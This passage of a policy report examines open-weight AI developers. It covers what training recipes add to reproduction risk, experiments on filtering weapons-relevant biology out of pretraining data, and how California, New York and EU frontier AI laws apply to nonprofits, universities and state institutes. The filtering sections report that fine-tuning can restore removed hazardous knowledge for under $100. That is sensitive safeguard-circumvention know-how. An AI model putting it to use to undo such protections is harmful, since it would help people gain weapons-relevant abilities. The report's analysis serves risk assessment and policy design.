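| Data behind R1's distilled models | Light-R1, AM | Under 4 months | Not given in the survey | Yes, in contest maths |

The cheapest copies all started from another developer's weights, and several were also trained on a stronger model's answers. If an agreement kept outsiders from getting either, training recipes would be their main remaining help.

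### When a recipe would add danger

Leading companies probably learn little from noncommercial recipes, as the history of Tülu 3 suggests. But those companies would be the ones signing an agreement, and the concern is what outsiders could do with the recipes. A recipe, like a set of weights, adds little danger if it only gives outsiders something they can already download. The Olmo 3 recipe, for instance, produces a model that Ai2 gives away. A recipe would add more danger if a noncommercial developer built a model with an ability that the companies were withholding, kept the weights private, and published a full account of how it built the model.

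Computing power would still limit who could use such an account. At Olmo's cost per operation, a training run of 10^26 operations would cost about $250 million even with a perfect recipe. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Puro-2B* that reproducing SmolLM3, a fully open model with only 3 billion parameters, would cost $719,000. They describe such releases as "out of reach" for small laboratories.

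Luo and colleagues' own project shows how fast that barrier can fall for small models. The team, mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, couldn't get Nvidia's newest data-centre chips and used up to 96 gaming cards instead. Using mostly public datasets, it trained a 2-billion-parameter model from scratch for $6,900 of computing time. Its analysis suggests that $4,400 is enough to match Qwen2-1.5B, a small Alibaba model from 2024. These figures exclude data preparation, trial experiments, failed runs and salaries, so they understate the project's full cost but are a fair guide to the computing bill for someone repeating it. The team has published its data, code and weights, which lets others avoid much of the excluded cost.

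A better training recipe partly substitutes for computing power, because it lets a follower reach the same ability with fewer chips. Each one that is published therefore makes limits on computing power somewhat less effective, though those limits still keep most groups from training the largest models.

Publishing recipes also helps safety researchers. Ai2 says outsiders have used its open releases to find unintended behaviour and gaps in medical knowledge, and to trace where a model's reasoning came from. Tracing an ability to its source often requires the training data, which also lets researchers check whether a developer removed dangerous material. However, the same data may let others work out what to put back.

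Much other research needs only the weights. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) argues that scientists should use open-weight models where they can, and that unjustified conclusions from closed ones are grounds for rejecting a paper. This is a good argument against closed models, but it gives weaker support for publishing every recipe. A developer worried about one ability could withhold the data and settings that produced it and still publish the rest. This would hinder research, but only to a limited extent unless that ability was what researchers most needed to study.

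### From small copies to large models

Small models can be a good guide to slightly larger ones. On 30 November 2026, Ai2 released Olmicro, a set of five models built with one recipe. The smallest, with 275 million parameters, takes about a day to pre-train on eight chips. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* reports that a trend line through the four smaller models predicted the average score of the largest, with 2.7 billion parameters, to within 0.3 points. Another developer could use such a trend to test changes cheaply on small models before paying for a large run.

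But the largest Olmicro model has only about twice as many parameters as the next one down. Training it took roughly 9 × 10^22 operations, so a run of 10^26 would be more than a thousand times larger. Larger runs can hit problems that small runs never encounter, such as the instability that led MBZUAI to discard parts of K2 Horizon's training. An average score can also rise smoothly while one dangerous skill appears suddenly or not at all.

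The record of past copies probably makes reproduction look easier than it is, because people announce successes and quietly abandon failures. Leahy's failure is public only because he announced the model before testing it properly. None of these projects tried to copy a clearly dangerous ability. They show that outsiders can rebuild general language and maths skills within months when they have suitable weights or a good recipe, and that a model 20 times larger can take them years.

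## Experiments on filtering dangerous knowledge out of open training data

A developer that publishes everything can still choose what its model learns. Pre-training data filtering removes text on a dangerous subject before training starts, so the model never learns it. Most other safeguards stop working once people can download the weights, so filtering is the main one that an agreement could ask of a developer that won't withhold them. Experiments since 2025 suggest that filtering works fairly well for biology and costs developers very little. But in the cases tested so far, someone with the right data can reverse its effects for less than $100 of computing.

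### The Deep Ignorance study

The best-known experiment comes from EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, some with filtered data and some with unfiltered data. They wanted the filtered models to lack knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. To measure this safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of harmless questions on subjects close to weapons work, such as virology.

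The filter had two stages. Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model had compiled from research papers on those subjects. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of the terms and went straight into the training data. A small classifier (a model that sorts texts into categories) then selected which of the rest to remove. The team also tried a stricter filter without the classifier, which removed every document the blocklist had flagged.

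| Filter | Removed from pre-training | Removed from final stage | Hazard score, multiple choice | Hazard score, no options shown | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 8.4% | 9.4% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with classifier in the final stage | 8.4% | 5.0% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either hazard test. The multiple-choice column leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone, which matters because always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the full test. On the harder version, where the model doesn't see the options side by side, filtering reduced the score to roughly chance. General ability, the average of four tests of knowledge, common sense and reading, barely changed.

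Building and running the most thorough version of the filter took 0.83% as much compute as training the model. Running it took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or roughly $5,800 at $2 per chip-hour. The cost depends mainly on the amount of text, so it is a smaller share for bigger models. Sorting the 550 billion tokens took about 7.7 × 10^19 operations, on top of 1.8 × 10^20 to build the filter. Olmo 3 32B had ten times as much pre-training text, so the same filter would have added about:

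(10 × 7.7 × 10^19 + 1.8 × 10^20) / (1.1 × 10^24) ≈ 0.09%

The team then tried to put the knowledge back through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a chosen set of texts. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't weaken the filter's effect, but it quickly undid the post-training safeguards. Many people fine-tune open models for innocent reasons, and they could remove those safeguards by accident.

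### Supplied text and other gaps

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant summary was in the prompt. A model with a search tool could find such text itself. The team notes that a person with the same tool could read the text directly, so the model might add little. That argument is reasonable for a weak model, but less so for one that can explain and combine what it reads.

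Circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, made the models worse at using supplied text. It worked well alongside filtering, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and supplied text. The team also tried adding false information about biology to the training data, but this gave no clear benefit over filtering alone.

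O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic language or agreeing to harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Hacking knowledge may be difficult to filter out because hacking draws on ordinary programming skill that developers want their models to have, and the Deep Ignorance experiments did not test it.

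The models were also much weaker than current ones. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the full WMDP-Bio test, and none of the models could work as a chatbot or an agent. The results are good evidence that filtering removes factual knowledge from a small model, but they provide little evidence about whether a capable agent could work out the missing facts.

### Anthropic's results

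Anthropic published a similar experiment the same month, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report that filtering reduced a model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Since guessing would score 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

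(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 33%

On the same basis, the two Deep Ignorance filters in the table removed 42% and 50% of the advantage on multiple-choice questions. This is only a rough comparison because the experiments covered different subjects and questions, but it suggests that the results were closer than the headline findings. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge. They found that a classifier's test results could be misleading, because the one that best recognised hazardous text in artificial examples made the filter worse when they added it as a second check on real training data.

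Anthropic later decided not to rely on filtering against chemical and biological misuse. A member of its safeguards staff said narrow filters had little effect, while broader ones would probably have removed much of the science that makes the models useful to researchers. The company prefers classifiers that monitor what users ask and what the model answers. Open-weight developers don't have that option, so they could reasonably accept a greater loss of scientific knowledge than Anthropic would.

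### Larger models and finer filters

Later studies mostly find that filtering affects larger models more. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical words and phrases inside them (token filtering). Their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the compute after document filtering, and a seven-thousandth after token filtering. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology than document filtering did.

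Both methods depend on correctly identifying what to remove, and Rathi and Radford found that even a few labelling errors made filtering much less effective. To reduce this problem, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a way to concentrate the unwanted knowledge in a chosen set of parameters during training, so that the developer can then delete them. When some labels were wrong, this gave a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge than filtering did. Rathi and Radford also warn that the trend could reverse in very large models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses.

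Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, found the same benefit from scale in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved at predicting the effects of mutations only 36% as much as unfiltered ones for viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

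### How cheaply the knowledge comes back

Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all of the lost ability by fine-tuning on the removed proteins. The computing cost between $47 and $79 even for their largest model. They also estimate that reversing the Deep Ignorance filter would cost less than $100 if suitable data were available. This estimate appears to conflict with a statement by Stephen Casper, who co-led the Deep Ignorance study. He said in a University of Oxford announcement (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts".

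The measurements themselves don't conflict. Ten times the resistance of earlier safeguards is a real improvement, but those safeguards took almost no effort to remove. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not very much, and expect getting good data to be the greater obstacle. They point out that making the WMDP questions and datasets cost more than $200,000, and that truly dangerous material would need rarer expertise. This seems right for biological weapons, but most protein sequences are already public.

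The studies disagree about whether filtered knowledge is harder to restore in larger models. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed more data as well as more computing. Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed less data as a share of pre-training. The difference may be partly because Maiwald and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of data, while Rathi and Radford trained larger models on more. Nobody has published such a test on a model the size of K2 Horizon.

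The effect of filtering may last longer if the model is also trained against the removed material. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then periodically used some of it to push the model away from predicting medical text correctly. Their largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, then needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to match an unfiltered model at predicting such papers, about twenty times the 0.10 million needed with filtering alone. The method did little damage to general ability, but 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of what the model was trained on.

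It is also far below the 300 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance study, but the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly get better at predicting medical papers by learning their style and vocabulary, whereas answering specialised questions requires knowing particular facts. The DETER figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how long a filter would stop someone seeking a weapon.

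Filtering would still stop some amateurs, the people a biological safeguard is mainly meant to stop. They can download a model but may not know how to fine-tune it or what data to use. But specialists routinely add subjects to open models. *Jais 3* (2026), for example, describes models made by training K2 Horizon further on Arabic, which raised their average Arabic scores by 9 to 35 points. One skilled person could restore a dangerous subject in the same way and put the altered model online for everyone else.

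### Which developers filter

The Arc Institute already filters hazardous material out of the training data for its DNA models. It trained Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (a group that includes animals and plants). *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal representations still contained some information about how harmful a virus is. Evo 2 did 77% better on the paper's test for this information than a general language model, but the comparison is weak because the language model was not built to read genomes. *ViroBench* (2026) found that another DNA model trained without viral sequences was still good at classifying viruses. It may have learned from the remains of ancient viruses in other organisms' DNA, which a filter based on species would miss.

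It is unclear whether Ai2, MBZUAI or TII filter weapons knowledge out of their language models' training data. Ettinger and colleagues describe removing test questions from Olmo 3's data, but they did so to keep its scores fair. Outsiders could search the published data of Olmo 3 and K2 Horizon for hazardous material, which they can't do for most company models. TII has released only some of Falcon's data, so searching it would prove less.

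The Apertus team respects website opt-outs and removes personal information and toxic language. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) extends the opt-outs and licence checks to images and audio. None of these filters targets weapons knowledge, but the project has the expertise to add one that does, since Hernández-Cano and colleagues list Martin Jaggi, who co-wrote *DETER*, as one of its three leaders.

A nonprofit that starts from a company's weights, as Ai2 did with Tülu 3, can't filter the data those weights were trained on, so its model inherits whatever the company's model has learned. An agreement that required filtering would therefore have to cover the developer of the base model.

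### What a filtered release can include

Filtering is compatible with full openness. The removed documents were never part of the training data, so a fully open release doesn't have to include them. O'Brien and colleagues released their training data, filtering code and 18 models, but kept the removed documents private.

Even so, if a developer publishes both its original pool of text and its final training mix, anyone can compare them to find the documents the developer considered most dangerous. Most of those documents may already be public, but sorting them from other text is much of the work of collecting them. Ai2 published both the pool and the mix for Olmo 3, so if it began filtering for hazards, it would need to filter the pool too before publishing it.

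The filter itself is also sensitive, because a classifier that removes dangerous text can be used just as well to find it. Newer tools are more precise. *Bergson* (2026) describes software that traces a model's biosecurity knowledge to individual tokens in its training data. Removing the most influential 10% of tokens worsened the model's performance about 21 times as much as removing a random 10%. Developers could use this to make filters that remove less of the useful science, but a published list of those tokens would help someone trying to restore the knowledge. The post *Is there a safe version of the common crawl* calls for a public web dataset with the dangerous parts removed or labelled. Removing them would help small developers that can't afford to build a filter, but labelling them would show everyone where the dangerous material is.

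A developer could publish the cleaned data, the subjects it filtered, the share of text removed at each stage, the classifier's error rates and the results of tests with and without the filter. It could share the removed documents and the classifier only with a trusted outside tester, such as the UK AI Security Institute. It should not publish an unfiltered version of the model. O'Brien and colleagues released unfiltered models, but these were weaker than others of similar size that anyone could already download. Maiwald and colleagues were more cautious. They described their methods in detail but withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code.

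Keeping the rest of the recipe private would add little protection. Someone could use it to retrain the whole model without the filter, but fine-tuning the released model would be far cheaper.

Partial secrecy prevents outsiders from fully checking what a developer removed. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress historical events or political views, and that developers who reuse filtered public data can inherit the gaps without knowing it. This is a particular concern when a government funds the developer, so the outside tester should not answer to that government. But inherited gaps could also help an agreement. If Ai2 filtered dangerous biology out of its public datasets, developers that trained on them would get some of the protection even if they had never joined the agreement.

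## How frontier AI laws classify nonprofits, universities and state bodies

No noncommercial developer is known to have trained a model large enough for California's or New York's frontier AI law to apply. Both laws start at 10^26 training operations, about 16 times the number used to train Apertus. If Ai2 or Marin trained a model that large, it would have to publish a short report on it, but neither law sets a fine for failing to do so. A rich university could be subject to every requirement in California's law, while a government institute might be exempt from all of New York's. The European Union's AI Act has a much lower threshold and covers public bodies and models released for free, so it already affects some of these developers.

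### Two tiers of duties

California and New York both define a frontier developer as a person who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to BillSponsor's *New York Senate Bill 8828* (2026).

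The table is based on SB 53 and New York's *A. 9449*, the Assembly version of the bill the governor signed.

| Duty | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new model | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Every frontier developer, within 15 days | Every frontier developer, within 72 hours |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer |
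| Let safety staff report dangers without retaliation | Every frontier developer | No such duty |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Large developers only | Large developers only |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments with each new model | Large developers only | Large developers only |
| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers only | Large developers only |
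| File ownership details and share the regulator's costs | No such duty | Large developers only |

The basic report only has to give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. It doesn't have to include a safety test, and an ordinary model card (the page of information that accompanies a download) is enough. Ai2 and MBZUAI already publish far more than this.

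Neither law sets fines for developers in the lower tier. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers. New York State Senate's *Section 1427* (2026) similarly limits the main penalties to large developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives private citizens no right to sue. A nonprofit that failed to report a deadly incident would break the law in both states, but prosecutors would need another law to punish it.

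California's whistleblower protection is an exception, because employees can enforce it themselves by suing any frontier developer, whatever its revenue. However, it covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would protect nobody at a small laboratory without such staff.

Even the upper tier doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A large developer must follow its own safety framework, so a promise in it to withhold weights is enforceable, but the developer chooses what to promise. The bill New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that rule.

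### How the state laws apply to open weights

Publishing weights counts as deployment in both states, because their definitions include making a model available for others to use, modify or copy. The definitions exclude sharing a model mainly so that others can help develop or evaluate it. Marin, which trains in public, could therefore argue that publishing an unfinished version isn't deployment and doesn't yet require a report. That argument would be much weaker for a finished model.

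The reporting rules fit open models badly. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to injury or death, but anyone can download Olmo's weights without authorisation. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, which includes help with a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. But a developer usually can't see how people use its open model, so it might learn of the harm from the news or never connect the harm to the model.

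The laws' definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A nonprofit could therefore point to a textbook that contains the same instructions, but not to a Chinese open-weight model that gives the same help. This makes the definition strict on open developers, who often defend a release by pointing to models already online.

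### How far these developers are from 10^26

With 23 billion active parameters, K2 Horizon would have reached 10^26 operations only after training on about:

10^26 / (6 × 23 × 10^9) ≈ 7.25 × 10^14 tokens

That is 725 trillion tokens, more than 40 times the 17 trillion it trained on. A model with about 6.5 times as many active parameters would reach the threshold with only about 6.5 times as many tokens. That would cost about $250 million, which Abu Dhabi could afford but few charities could.

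A developer becomes subject to the laws when it starts a run that it intends to take past 10^26. A developer planning such a run in public, as Marin does, would therefore have duties long before it had a model to release. A regulator would then have an early reason to talk to the developer, although neither law requires the developer to register the run.

Developers that start from someone else's weights can more easily stay outside the laws. Both states count the original training run when deciding whether a modified model meets the computing threshold. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power itself. On the most natural reading, a nonprofit that used 10^24 operations to adapt a company's 10^26 model would not be a frontier developer, even if its version were more dangerous than the original. This gap will matter more as post-training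 accounts for more of what models can do.

New York's definition of a person could cover leaderless projects, such as those that Nous Research's Psyche network might one day support. New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026) includes joint ventures, associations and any "group of persons acting in concert". The state could therefore treat volunteers who pool their computers for one training run as a single developer, though it would still have to identify them.

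### Whether grants count as revenue

Neither law defines "annual gross revenues". American charities report gifts and grants as revenue in their tax filings, so a regulator could reasonably count them too. Ai2 could argue that the term ordinarily means income from sales, and that the threshold was meant to identify large businesses.

Ai2 is currently below the upper tier whether or not grants count. It would need to receive more than $500 million in a calendar year to enter it. The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia awarded Ai2 $152 million in 2025, spread over five years, or about $30 million a year.

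Donated computing power makes the question harder because the same tax form counts donated equipment as revenue but leaves out the free use of someone else's equipment. If a donor gave Open Athena $600 million worth of chips, it could become a large developer the following year. If the donor instead let it use the same chips for free, Open Athena could train an identical model but might have almost no revenue on paper.

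Universities, by contrast, have large revenues from tuition, hospitals and research contracts. Stanford takes in billions of dollars a year. If it trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, it would be a large frontier developer and would need a safety framework under California law. Open Athena, which took over Marin from Stanford, would have only the lower-tier duties for the same model. A university could therefore reduce its legal duties by moving a project to an independent nonprofit, although there is no sign that Marin moved for this reason.

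A developer's revenue also includes that of its affiliates, meaning any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. A large donation doesn't amount to control, so Nvidia's revenue wouldn't count towards Ai2's. But if one wealthy founder controlled both a nonprofit laboratory and a big company, the company's revenue could put the laboratory in the upper tier.

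### Whether a government is a "person"

New York's definition of a person lists individuals, companies and associations, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization", which appears to exclude government bodies. TII is a government institute, so it probably could not be a frontier developer under New York's law, no matter how large a model it trained. The government of Abu Dhabi probably could not be an affiliate of MBZUAI either, since an affiliate must also be a person.

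MBZUAI itself is harder to classify, because it is a university with its own management but the state founded and funds it. If it counts as nongovernmental, New York might still be able to add the revenue of other organisations that Abu Dhabi controls, because two persons under common control are affiliates even if their controller isn't a person. The revenue of the emirate's national oil company would easily exceed $500 million. But a court would then have to treat the state oil company as nongovernmental too, which seems implausible.

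SB 53 does not define "person". California's courts usually assume that general words in a statute exclude government agencies unless the legislature says otherwise. In *Wells v. One2One Learning Foundation* (2006), the state's supreme court held that public school districts were not persons under California's False Claims Act, but that the nonprofits running charter schools were. By the same reasoning, SB 53 would cover Stanford and Ai2 but perhaps not the University of California, which is a public body. That would be odd, because SB 53 also includes plans for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California.

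New York also has explicit academic exemptions. The New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026) exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they are doing academic research on AI models. It places no such condition on its exemption for Empire AI, a state-backed consortium that runs a shared computing centre for New York's universities and research institutions. Gluck notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* that California has no equivalent exemption.

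It is unclear whether a university is still doing academic research when it publishes a finished model for anyone to use. Researchers could argue that publishing weights is how they share results. The exemption would be harder to claim if the university promoted the model to businesses or sold access to it. EPFL and MBZUAI could not claim it in any case, because they are not in New York. The law can still apply to their models, since it covers any frontier model "operating in whole or in part" in the state, and New Yorkers can download theirs.

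The next table shows how the statutes would apply to each organisation if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and released it. The answers are interpretations of the statutes, and no court has ruled on any of them.

| Developer | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Open Athena (Marin) | Lower tier | Lower tier |
| Stanford University | Upper tier | Upper tier |
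| New York University | Upper tier | Exempt for academic research |
| University of California | Possibly not covered | Probably not covered |
| TII | Unclear | Probably not covered |
| MBZUAI | Unclear | Unclear |

### What sovereign immunity would allow

If California decided that TII or MBZUAI was a person with enough revenue for the upper tier, it would still have to take a foreign state body to court. The US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act protects foreign governments and their agencies from most lawsuits, but it makes an exception for commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that whether an activity is commercial depends on what kind of act it is, regardless of the government's reasons. Issuing bonds was commercial because private companies do it too.

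Private companies also publish model weights, which would help California argue that doing so is trade. A state institute could reply that giving something away isn't trade, but that reply would be weaker for a model that cloud companies sell access to, as some do with K2 Horizon. Even if California won a judgment, it could have trouble collecting the money, because a foreign state's property in the United States has its own protection. MBZUAI would be easier to pursue than TII because its Institute of Foundation Models has a laboratory in California.

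Immunity affects penalties more than duties. MBZUAI might well publish the reports anyway, since it wants American researchers and companies to use its models. But a state institute that refused would probably face years of litigation before it paid any penalty.

### What the EU AI Act asks of open developers

The EU's AI Act defines a provider as a person, public authority, agency or "other body" that develops a model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, whether or not it charges for the model. A foreign government institute can therefore be a provider, and nonprofit status does not exempt a developer. The duties on general-purpose models apply regardless of the provider's revenue.

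The Act excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. EleutherAI's Pythia models come close to that description, but Apertus and Olmo fit it less well. The Swiss team built Apertus for public use, and a company sells access to it. Ai2 promotes Olmo to businesses as well as researchers. A separate exclusion covers research and testing before a model reaches the market, but it ends at release.

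A nonprofit could also argue that it falls outside the EU's definition of making a product available on the market, which covers free products but requires commercial activity. The European Commission's general guide to product law says that nonprofits can be engaged in commercial activity, depending on factors such as how regularly they supply a product and what they intend. Ai2 releases models regularly and invites companies to use them, so it would be unwise to rely on this argument. A student who put one model online might have a better case.

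In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission used 10^23 operations as a rough test of whether a model that generates text or images is general-purpose. Olmo 3 32B, at 1.1 × 10^24, is well above that level. The largest of Ai2's small Olmicro models, at about 9 × 10^22, is just below it.

The EU AI Act normally gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties: to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. It removes the first two for a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Developers outside the EU that meet these conditions, such as Ai2 and the Swiss universities, also don't need to appoint a representative there. Open-source developers must still have a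 copyright policy and publish the data summary, which is why the Act could influence how the Apertus team chose its data.

A developer loses these benefits if it makes money from the model. Under the Commission's guidelines, monetisation includes charging commercial users for a licence, requiring people to buy support before they can use the model, and offering it only on a site that charges or carries advertising. Optional paid services don't necessarily count. Ai2 and the Apertus team let anyone download their models for free, so receiving grants should not disqualify them. An unrelated company sells access to Apertus, but that should not disqualify the Apertus team either.

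The exemption also ends when a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, and must reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Training Apertus took 63% of 10^25 operations, and training Olmo 3 32B took about 11%. Apertus would have crossed the threshold if it had been trained on about 24 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. Universities could therefore realistically reach 10^25, but 10^26 is still remote.

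The two thresholds also count slightly different things. The AI Act's preamble includes computing spent on generating artificial training data, which SB 53 does not mention. K2 Horizon trained on about 10 trillion tokens of AI-written text. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so if a model with 30 billion active parameters had written all of it, that would have added:

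2 × (30 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^23 FLOP

K2 Horizon's total compute would rise from about 2.4 × 10^24 to 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, still less than a third of the EU threshold of 10^25. The models that generated the text would have needed about 380 billion active parameters on average to push the total over the threshold.

A provider above the EU threshold can contest the presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing such risk because of its abilities or reach. A model trained with little compute but with unusually dangerous abilities could therefore fall under the full rules in the EU, while California and New York would have to change their laws to cover it.

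The EU can also punish developers that have little revenue. The Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and its enforcement powers began in August 2026. A €15 million fine would be large for Ai2. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or recall a model, though for open weights the order would have to come before release to be effective.

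### Why New York dropped its compute-cost test

New York's original law would have treated a rich nonprofit much more like a company. According to JD Supra, it defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing to train. A developer that had trained at least one such model and spent over $100 million on computing for them counted as a large developer, regardless of its sales. At Olmo's cost per operation, a single training run of 10^26 operations would have made Ai2 a large developer. Under the final law, the same run would leave Ai2 in the lower tier, where it would not face fines.

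Governor Kathy Hochul replaced this test to match California. National Law Review reports that she wanted "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states". Her opening proposal copied SB 53 almost word for word, and legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that closer alignment may make it easier for companies to comply in both states. None of these accounts suggests that anyone found revenue a better measure of danger or was considering nonprofits.

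Universities played some part in the opposition. The Verge's *New York’s landmark AI safety bill was defanged* describes a campaign by the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and research institutions that told legislators the bill was "unworkable". Its members included New York University and Cornell, which the bill would have exempted for academic research. Membership doesn't prove that those universities approved of the campaign, but the exemption did not keep a group with academic members from fighting the bill.

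The old cost test also had faults. If the cost of computing fell by more than 60%, a training run of 10^26 operations that now costs $250 million would cost less than $100 million and fall outside the law entirely. Under the final version, its developer would still have at least the basic duties. The old test would also require someone to put a price on donated chips.

The rewrite also removed a rule that could have mattered more to these developers. The original law covered distilled models, which learn from a larger model's output, if they cost more than $5 million to train. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* confirms that the final law leaves them out. K2 Horizon probably cost around $6 million to train, so it might have counted as a frontier model if another frontier model had written most of the AI-generated text in its training data. Even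 then, MBZUAI would have had no obligations until its total spending on such models passed $100 million. Still, the rule accounted for developers getting much of an expensive model's ability cheaply, which a threshold based only on computing misses.

### Whether revenue is a sensible dividing line

There are good reasons to ask less of small developers. A company with billions in revenue can hire people to write frameworks and file quarterly reports, while Open Athena had ten employees when it announced its largest model. Revenue is also easy to check, and a developer knows last year's figure before it starts a training run. In SB 53, California's legislature said it wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", whose models it considered less dangerous for now.

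The revenue test is weak because downloaded weights are equally dangerous whoever published them. Giving a model away also tends to keep revenue down, so the test is most lenient towards developers whose releases nobody can reverse, while big companies that can still withdraw a model must publish a framework.

The argument about compliance burdens is also weak at this scale. A developer that can obtain $250 million worth of computing can probably afford a few people to assess the risks. A donor that provides the computing could pay for those people too. Lighter paperwork makes more sense for a university training a model like Apertus, but the American laws already exclude such models because they are too small.

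For now, these developers fall below the compute threshold, so the revenue test does not affect whether the laws cover them. Even without that test, New York and California would have no power over K2 Horizon. To cover future models like it, they would need a lower compute threshold or a threshold based on what models can do.

California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models that come from smaller companies or are behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need new legislation. The state's technology department must recommend any changes to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited academics and open-source developers, among others, to comment before June 2026.

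The review could lead the law to cover more noncommercial developers or fewer. The department has to consider whether "large frontier developer" covers well-resourced developers, and a nonprofit with $250 million of donated computing is well resourced whatever its sales. But the department also has to keep the definition of "frontier model" focused on the frontier, which could mean raising the compute threshold as companies train larger models. A higher threshold would exclude more noncommercial models even as they became more capable. In New York, the new oversight office can write some rules itself, but the thresholds are in the statute.

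### Federal proposals and the White House

Members of Congress have made three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law as of early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

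| Proposal | Main approach | Most relevant feature for open developers |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Evaluation and disclosure, without binding federal safety standards | The July version set duties by the developer's size |
| MONITOR Act | Licensing | A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Safety frameworks, incident reports and government evaluators | Emergency power to stop dangerous models, and liability for harm to third parties |

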